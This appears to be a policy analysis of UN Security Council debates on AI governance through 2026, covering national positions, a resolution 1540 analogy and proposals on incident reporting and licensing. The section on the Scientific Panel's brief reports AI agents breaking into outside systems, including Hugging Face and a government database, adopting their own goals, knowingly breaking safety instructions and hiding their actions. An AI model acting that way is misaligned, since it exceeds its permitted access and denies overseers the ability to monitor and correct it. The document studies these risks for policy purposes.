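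For the United States, Michael Kratsios, who directed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" over AI governance, though he did not dispute the Council's right to discuss AI. He argued that broad regulation stifles innovation, concentrates power and makes governments more likely to use AI for tyranny. He also dismissed "so-called existential risk" as an ideological fixation and an obstacle to progress. In his view, responsible use would spread through national decisions, cooperation between governments and exports of American technology. He acknowledged that improper use could weaken deterrence and destabilise relations between states.

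His concern about central control is somewhat valid for an international regulator that could decide which systems companies may build, but much less so for the Panel, which only reviews evidence. The United States still voted against appointing the Panel's members five months later.

Russia asked members not to read its objection to the Council handling AI as an objection to the whole UN, and it welcomed both the Panel and the Dialogue. It can therefore support the Panel as an Assembly body while opposing a formal role for it in the Council. The United States can accept a Council discussion of a particular AI threat while refusing to treat the Panel as an authority on it. Both permanent members would therefore object to a permanent arrangement between the Panel and the Council, but for different reasons, and a concession to one would not satisfy the other. For example, keeping AI in the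 Assembly would suit Russia, but the United States would still object to UN governance of AI.

### China's position and the demand for access

China went further than Russia in accepting a role for the Council. Its executive vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, called the Council "indispensable" to advancing AI governance and managing non-traditional security risks. He wanted it to explore the use of AI in peacekeeping and to promote a joint response to its misuse by terrorists and criminals. China also supported a central role for the UN and welcomed the Panel and the Dialogue.

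Ma also criticised countries that put "high fences around a small yard", a phrase associated with American restrictions on technology exports. He promised developing countries 200 training programmes on AI and the digital economy. China and the United States both offered to spread AI, but China wanted to do so under UN governance, which the United States opposed.

Developing countries had their own concerns about access. Algeria's foreign minister, Ahmed Attaf, said Africa had 18 per cent of the world's population but only 1 per cent of its capacity to store and process data, according to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*. He put the continent's internet coverage at 38 per cent, compared with a global average above 68 per cent. Attaf also said Africa refused to be a "lab rat" for new technologies, especially military ones,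 and Somalia's president warned of "digital colonialism".

Kenya said this was a security problem as well as an economic one, because countries without their own experts are more exposed to espionage and manipulation, and those that supply data and talent but depend on foreign systems have little control over how the systems work. It wanted developing countries to help write the rules for AI. The Maldives asked for an international arrangement to give small island states access to computing power, safe models and cheap finance.

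The Council can do little about most of this, since it does not fund data centres or train engineers. The Panel can study the gaps, and Guterres had asked for regional balance among its members. Algeria said the Dialogue would succeed only if it addressed sovereignty, equal access and rules for military AI. The Dialogue can take up the first two, but its mandate excludes military AI.

### A resolution 1540 for AI

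Morocco suggested that the Council consider an approach similar to resolution 1540 to keep AI capabilities away from terrorists and other non-state actors. The Council adopted that resolution in 2004 under Chapter VII of the Charter, which covers threats to the peace, so every member state must comply. States must not support non-state actors that try to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and must prohibit such attempts in national law. They must also secure related materials and control their borders and exports. A Council committee reviews states' reports on what they have done to comply.

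Morocco did not explain how this would work for AI. The Council could determine that terrorist access to certain AI capabilities threatens the peace, and require each state to outlaw the deliberate supply of those capabilities. States might have to make developers protect their models from theft, test them for dangerous abilities before release and check who is buying large amounts of computing power. A committee could collect reports and help states without the necessary laws. States would still enforce the rules themselves, so the UN would not need inspectors.

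Resolution 1540 may already make part of this possible. It covers technology that could help someone design or produce a weapon of mass destruction, if a treaty, a multilateral arrangement or a national control list includes it. If a government put an AI model with such abilities on its own list, the resolution's duties would probably apply to that model.

The analogy is weaker for AI in general. Resolution 1540 concerns weapons that states had already defined and regulated by treaty, whereas the same AI model can write a business letter or malicious software. States have not agreed on a list of dangerous AI capabilities. Border controls also do little to stop files sent over the internet, and a developer cannot recall every copy of a model it has released for anyone to download.

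The Panel's assessments of civilian models could inform such a list, but the Council itself would have to decide which capabilities were too dangerous. The plan relies on national law, so the United States might find it easier to accept than a central regulator. Russia's complaint about representation would be harder to answer, because 15 states would be making law for all the others. Critics of resolution 1540 raised the same objection in 2004.

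### The joint statement of December 2025

The Council adopted no text at the debate, and its members did not agree on one afterwards. On 31 December 2025, the last day of its Council term, Slovenia initiated the *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence and International Peace and Security* (2025). Only Denmark, Greece and France, a permanent member, joined it.

According to the Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*, the four countries recognised AI's benefits and risks and said its use must comply with international law. They promised to "remain seized" of AI's implications for the Council's mandate, meaning they would keep the subject under consideration. They took no position on how the world should govern AI. The Stimson Center argues that this leaves room for interested members to monitor security risks without settling the dispute over the Council's authority. That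 is a fair reading, but the statement does not bind the other 11 members.

South Korea also left the Council at the end of 2025. Latvia, which joined in January 2026, had promised during the debate to continue South Korea's work and present AI as an urgent issue of peace and security. The Council's work on AI depends on individual members, which is a weakness because five of its ten elected members leave every year.

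### An expert group and the small-arms precedent

Security Council Report proposed a more lasting arrangement in its March 2026 study, an Informal Expert Group on Technology, Peace and Security. The group would help members bring technology into the Council's existing work on subjects such as sanctions and peacekeeping. The organisation also recommended that the UN Secretariat compile the Council's agreed language on technology, so that members would not have to start each negotiation from scratch.

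Members can form such a group without consensus in the Council. Germany and others set one up on climate and security in 2020, although the Council remained divided on the subject. A technology group could invite Panel members to explain their findings in private, without a procedural vote and even if the United States or Russia did not attend. It would be the easiest way to give Council diplomats regular access to the Panel, but it could not commit the Council to anything. The climate group, for example, was already meeting when Russia vetoed a draft resolution on climate and security in December 2021.

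Security Council Report also wants closer cooperation between the Council and the Assembly. On small arms, for example, the wider UN membership sets standards and the Council applies them to particular conflicts. In 2001, a UN conference convened by the Assembly adopted a programme against the illicit trade in these weapons, and in 2005 the Assembly adopted an instrument on marking and tracing them. In 2013, the Council urged states to carry out both in resolution 2117, its first on small arms. The Council also deals with the weapons through arms embargoes and the mandates of peace operations.

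This model fits AI-enabled cyberattacks fairly well. As the same study explains, states have agreed that they should not knowingly let anyone use their territory for internationally wrongful acts involving information technology, and the Assembly has endorsed this norm. If attackers in one state used AI to shut down a neighbouring state's power grid, the Council could judge the first state's conduct by that norm. The evidence might still be inconclusive, because investigators can trace an attack to a device without learning who ordered it.

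The comparison fails for the development of frontier AI, because the Assembly has not adopted detailed standards that the Council could apply. It has only called in general terms for safe and trustworthy systems, and neither of its AI bodies can set detailed standards. For military AI, the Assembly has affirmed that international law applies, but it has not agreed on anything as specific as the rules for marking and tracing rifles.

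## The 2026 meetings on frontier AI and conflict

The Security Council met twice on AI in September 2026, under France's presidency. On 2 September, members held a closed informal interactive dialogue on practical uses of AI in preventing and resolving conflicts. On 23 September, they held a public ministerial meeting on the dangers of frontier AI. The Scientific Panel had published its first thematic brief two days earlier, so for the first time the Council had a Panel assessment of its subject before a meeting.

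The dialogue dealt with the less divisive subject. *The United Nations Security Council in the Age of AI Conflict: Aware but Unwired*, the September study from the Center on International Cooperation, said that permanent members that are developing military AI would probably resist rules on it. It suggested that the Council might more easily begin by using AI in its own work, such as mediation and peacekeeping, because members could do this without agreeing on regulation.

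### The Panel's brief on AI agents

An AI agent is software that carries out tasks on its own for a user. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that AI agents had in recent months broken into outside computer systems, including an Australian government database and the systems of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts open-source AI models.

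The Panel's brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, is about the Hugging Face case, which involved agents that OpenAI was testing. It draws on disclosures by both companies, wider research, and an investigation by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems.

Yoshua Bengio, who had briefed the Council in 2025, now co-chaired the Panel with Maria Ressa of the Philippines. In the Panel's 2026 press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, he said three conditions had now come together outside a laboratory: a misaligned goal (one that conflicts with what people intend), the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. Researchers had long warned, he said, that these conditions could lead to loss of control.

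The Panel said the immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. It was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. If that is right, better security will help only for a time, because a more capable agent might understand a safeguard and plan around it. The Panel did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control was or when it might happen, but it did not treat this uncertainty as evidence that people would stay in control.

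The Panel also found that AI failures can cross national borders and that no single company or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern. It suggested that keeping AI safe might now be a task for "collective security" and not only for companies. Collective security, in which states respond together to a threat against any of them, is the idea behind the Council. The Panel reviewed practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options for decision-makers, but it did not recommend that the Council or anyone else take action.

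Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and Petter Ericson argued in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (2026) that the Panel had treated the breach mainly as a failure of the model when it should have examined failures of corporate oversight. They said the Panel had sidelined corporate liability, an established remedy, in favour of technical fixes. They also questioned the Panel's choice of case and criticised its lack of openness.

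The Panel did acknowledge the poor cybersecurity, so the disagreement is partly about emphasis, but it still affects the Council's role. National courts and regulators can deal with much of the problem if careless companies are the main cause. The case for international action is stronger if nobody yet knows how to train reliable agents, because every country that hosts or uses them then shares the problem.

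### France's case for the Council's mandate

The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired the briefing on 23 September. Security Council Report described it as the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). Earlier briefers had warned of similar dangers, but at meetings on AI in general.

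France argued that AI gives more people access to dual-use cyber, biological and chemical expertise, which can serve peaceful or harmful ends. This would bring AI within the Council's responsibility for peace and security. The argument has a good precedent in resolution 1540, which the Council adopted to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists and other non-state actors.

However, the precedent concerns people who intend harm, and a loss of control may involve no such person. The cross-border effects that the Panel described are a better basis for Council involvement in that case. The Council can investigate situations that might lead to international friction, and an AI agent that enters a foreign government's computers could cause a dispute between two states even if its developer meant no harm.

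Barrot also wanted people's ability to understand, assess and control the risks to keep pace with AI's capabilities. He urged states to write common rules within the UN and establish a global mechanism for governing AI, according to *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026), a Chinese-language report from the Xinhua news agency. Some members accepted the discussion but rejected the mechanism.

### The four briefers' proposals

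Bengio briefed the Council with three company heads: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face. The table compares their main proposals, as reported by Stanciuc and in Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

| Briefer | Incident reporting | Common standards | Verification | Licensing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
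| Bengio | A common definition of incidents and a shared reporting mechanism | Agreements to promote AI that is safe by design | No proposal reported | Licences for frontier AI |
| Altman | Fast reporting and classification, with secure channels for sharing threats | Standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks | Strong evidence of safety from companies before they build a system | No proposal reported |
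| Amodei | Notification of incidents significant to global security | Tests for misuse and loss of control | Systems that let states assess models and verify commitments | No proposal reported |
| Delangue | Mandatory sharing of full agent traces | Standards for monitoring and disclosing incidents | No proposal reported | No proposal reported |

All four wanted better incident reporting, but they differed on who should see the information. Altman wanted secure channels for governments, operators of critical infrastructure and technical experts. Delangue wanted companies to share full agent traces, the detailed records of what an agent did, with the wider community. These traces could help defenders recognise the next attack but could also show attackers a working method. One compromise would be to give investigators the full trace and publish it once the affected organisations had repaired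 their systems.

Amodei proposed notification only for incidents that matter to global security, which would keep the system small and perhaps easier for governments to accept. The Panel's finding that no country sees enough incidents to identify every pattern supports a lower threshold, since several minor failures may reveal a fault before a serious one does. Xinhua reported no proposal for who should receive the notifications. The Panel can analyse evidence that others publish but cannot demand it, and the Council has no technical staff for the task.

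Altman and Amodei agreed that countries needed common ways to test frontier models. Jack Clark, Amodei's colleague at Anthropic, had asked the Council for such methods in 2023. In 2026, Amodei also called for ways for governments to verify that others were keeping their commitments.

He suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already prohibits its parties from developing these weapons by any means, and resolution 1540 requires states to outlaw attempts by non-state actors. A new ban would therefore add little by itself. A ban with verification would add more, because the convention has no inspectorate, but it would be much harder to negotiate.

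Delangue told the Council that Hugging Face had used a Chinese AI model to defend itself because the model had fewer restrictions than comparable American tools, according to Chronicle.lu's *AI Leaders Warn UN of Security Risks as Systems Grow More Powerful* (2026), a Reuters report. His experience complicates the case for strict safety standards, since a restriction that stops an attacker may also stop the people repairing the damage. Delangue wanted wider use of open-source AI so that a few companies or countries would not control the technology, though this would also benefit his company. He warned against letting fear and science-fiction imagery drive decisions.

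Only Bengio called for licensing, under which a developer would need an authority's permission to build or release a frontier system. Altman came close, saying companies should not build systems without strong evidence that people can align them, monitor them and keep them safe. Under licensing, an authority would judge that evidence and could refuse permission, whereas a company that assesses its own evidence has a financial reason to approve its product. Altman also said that labs in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone, which implies some public control but leaves its form open. National governments would have to issue the licences, since no UN body has the power or staff to do so.

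### Bengio's two roles

Bengio came to the Council as a representative of the Panel. A French official gave his Panel position when listing the speakers, according to The Brussels Times' *AI executives to address UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026), and Xinhua and Stanciuc both identified him as the Panel's co-chair. His briefing combined Panel findings with personal views.

His account of agents that broke their instructions and tried to avoid detection closely matched the brief, as did his warning that countries could not contain the risks alone. His call for shared incident reporting went further than the brief, but it followed directly from the Panel's finding that nobody sees enough incidents.

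Other parts of the speech were Bengio's own judgement. He rejected the companies' claim that competition prevents them from slowing down: "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can." The Panel's summary of its brief contains no such judgement. He also called the dangers "real and imminent", while the Panel had declined to estimate when a severe loss of control might occur. The two statements are compatible if he meant cyberattacks by AI agents, which had already happened, but an ambassador could easily have taken his words as a Panel forecast.

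Bengio's licensing proposal is the clearest test of the rule against prescribing policy. The Assembly applied the rule to the Panel's reports, and members serve in a personal capacity, so he probably broke no formal rule. But in its *Preliminary Report*, the Panel described its whole mandate as "strictly scientific, non-political" and "not policy-prescriptive". A co-chair's call for governments to license companies is hard to reconcile with that description unless he makes clear that he is speaking for himself. Neither Xinhua nor Stanciuc reported that he did.

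Evidence and advice were already hard to separate when the brief came out. Qinghua Lu, another Panel member, said in the press release that "we need to adapt existing safeguards and develop new ones". UN News then reported the brief as a call for stronger safeguards, and Global Issues republished the article as *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026).

There is a reasonable argument for letting Panel members propose action as well as report findings when they brief the Council, since ambassadors want to know what they can do about a danger. But the United States already opposes the Panel, and mixing findings with advocacy makes both easier to dismiss. Bengio could avoid much of this problem by presenting the Panel's findings first and then making clear which proposals are his own.

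### The replies of the permanent members

Michael Kratsios again spoke for the United States. He accepted international dialogue on AI but said it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as the Center on International Cooperation reported. He also said that rapid progress in frontier AI was no reason to pause. That week, President Donald Trump called for leaving AI "exactly where it is". *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasted his position even with that of the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping.

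China's ambassador, Fu Cong, wanted countries to cooperate more closely and give equal weight to development and security. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) described China's position as a call for shared global governance. China does not oppose international oversight of AI within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). That position does not settle whether China would let outsiders examine Chinese models, which Amodei's verification proposal would probably require.

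Russia's deputy ambassador said that the first task in reducing AI's risks was to keep its functions under human control. He wanted each state to choose its own controls and any dialogue to be inclusive, intergovernmental and based on consensus. The intergovernmental condition is hard to reconcile with a briefing by three company heads and a scientist who does not represent a government. It also suggests that Russia would resist giving the Panel a regular role in the Council, although Russia had welcomed the Panel as an Assembly body.

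The British foreign secretary said governments had to ensure that AI was safe and AI companies were transparent, and strengthen their defences against AI accidents. He said countries could gain the technology's great benefits only with regulation. The United States, by contrast, had told the Council in 2025 that broad regulation stifles innovation.

France and China favoured a UN role in governing AI, Britain stressed regulation, and the United States and Russia wanted to keep control national. These differences do not rule out agreement on incident reporting. The Center on International Cooperation listed a narrow US–China deal on AI incidents among that week's developments. The United States can accept such a deal because it does not give an international body authority over American companies. A UN reporting system might be acceptable on similar terms, but the deal may also reduce the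 two countries' interest in building a UN system.

### The five gaps

In *Aware but Unwired*, the Center on International Cooperation identified five practical gaps in the Council's handling of AI. The September briefing touched on three of them without closing any.

The Council lacks structured access to technical expertise, which would give members regular advice and let them ask for more when a crisis began. On 23 September, it heard from four people with direct knowledge of the technology, including a co-chair of the Panel, but three of the four headed companies with a commercial interest in the outcome. The centre recommended recurring briefings, which would help, especially if independent scientists gave them.

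Responsibility for harm involving AI is also hard to establish with existing mechanisms. Delangue's traces would help investigators reconstruct what an agent did, and Amodei's verification systems might show whether a state had kept a promise. Neither would settle whether a state is responsible when a private company's agent acts without human direction. The Council would have to make that political judgement itself, probably with incomplete evidence.

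The centre's researchers also want members to clarify when AI amounts to a threat to the peace under Article 39. France gave only a reason for the Council to discuss frontier AI, which is a much lower threshold. Members could usefully consider a concrete case next, such as an AI agent that disables hospitals in several countries, and say what evidence they would need to call it a threat to the peace.

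The other two gaps concern the Council's everyday work. Members do not consistently consider AI when they discuss particular countries, and the general briefing of 23 September did not change this. The Council has also fallen behind the rest of the UN in using AI for tasks such as monitoring sanctions. The informal dialogue of 2 September addressed that subject, but the Council cannot use an informal meeting to instruct a peace operation to adopt a new tool.

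The same researchers argue that the Council's debates matter even when they produce no decisions. When states repeat ideas such as "meaningful human control" in the Council and the Assembly, they may gradually help form customary international law, which arises from general state practice that states accept as legally required. The September meeting gives this argument limited support. Russia and others spoke of human control but disagreed on who should ensure it. The company heads' statements do not count as state practice.

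### The open debate of November 2026

The Council discussed AI again on 24 November, in an open debate on resolving conflicts in an era of rapid technological change. Latvia, which held the presidency, had promised in 2025 to keep AI on the Council's agenda.

The day before, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados, Secretary-General António Guterres had urged states to develop within a year a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with credible and independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He also asked for more openness about serious incidents and near misses, so that countries could learn from one another. His term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to press states to meet the deadline.

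Guterres told the Council that the Assembly's Dialogue gives every country a voice in governing AI, and its Panel gives them all the same evidence. "We must use them to build effective cooperation," he said. According to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), he wanted this cooperation to produce common baselines for frontier AI, common methods of evaluating and verifying risks, and the safeguards those risks require.

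This was a more definite purpose than Guterres had given the Panel in his earlier speeches to the Council. The Panel could compare methods of evaluation and explain which risks they miss, and governments could use the Dialogue to seek common ground on baselines. Neither body could supply the independent oversight. Guterres said AI makers should be accountable in the same way as those in aviation, medicine and nuclear energy. Regulators in those fields have powers that the Panel and the Dialogue lack.

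Much of his speech concerned battlefield dangers, which the Panel is not allowed to assess. Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) reported that he warned about AI in targeting and in nuclear command systems, and said "killer robots must have no place in our future". In 2025, he had asked for a binding ban by 2026 on lethal autonomous weapons without human control. Five weeks before the end of 2026, he was still urging states to start negotiations. He also observed that the line between civilian and military technology was blurring, which will make it harder to apply the Panel's restriction to non-military AI.

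There is no sign that the three meetings produced a Council text on AI. The dialogue of 2 September could not, because it was informal, and reports of the briefing and the open debate describe speeches and proposals but no Council resolution or statement. Members did negotiate new language on technology for a presidential statement on terrorism, which they were due to adopt at a separate meeting on 11 September. That language was one reason the talks were tense, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) of that date.

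The reports also did not mention a standing arrangement with the Panel. France had invited Bengio to one meeting. Xinhua's account of Guterres's November speech does not include a request that the Council schedule regular briefings by the Panel or receive the Panel's reports.
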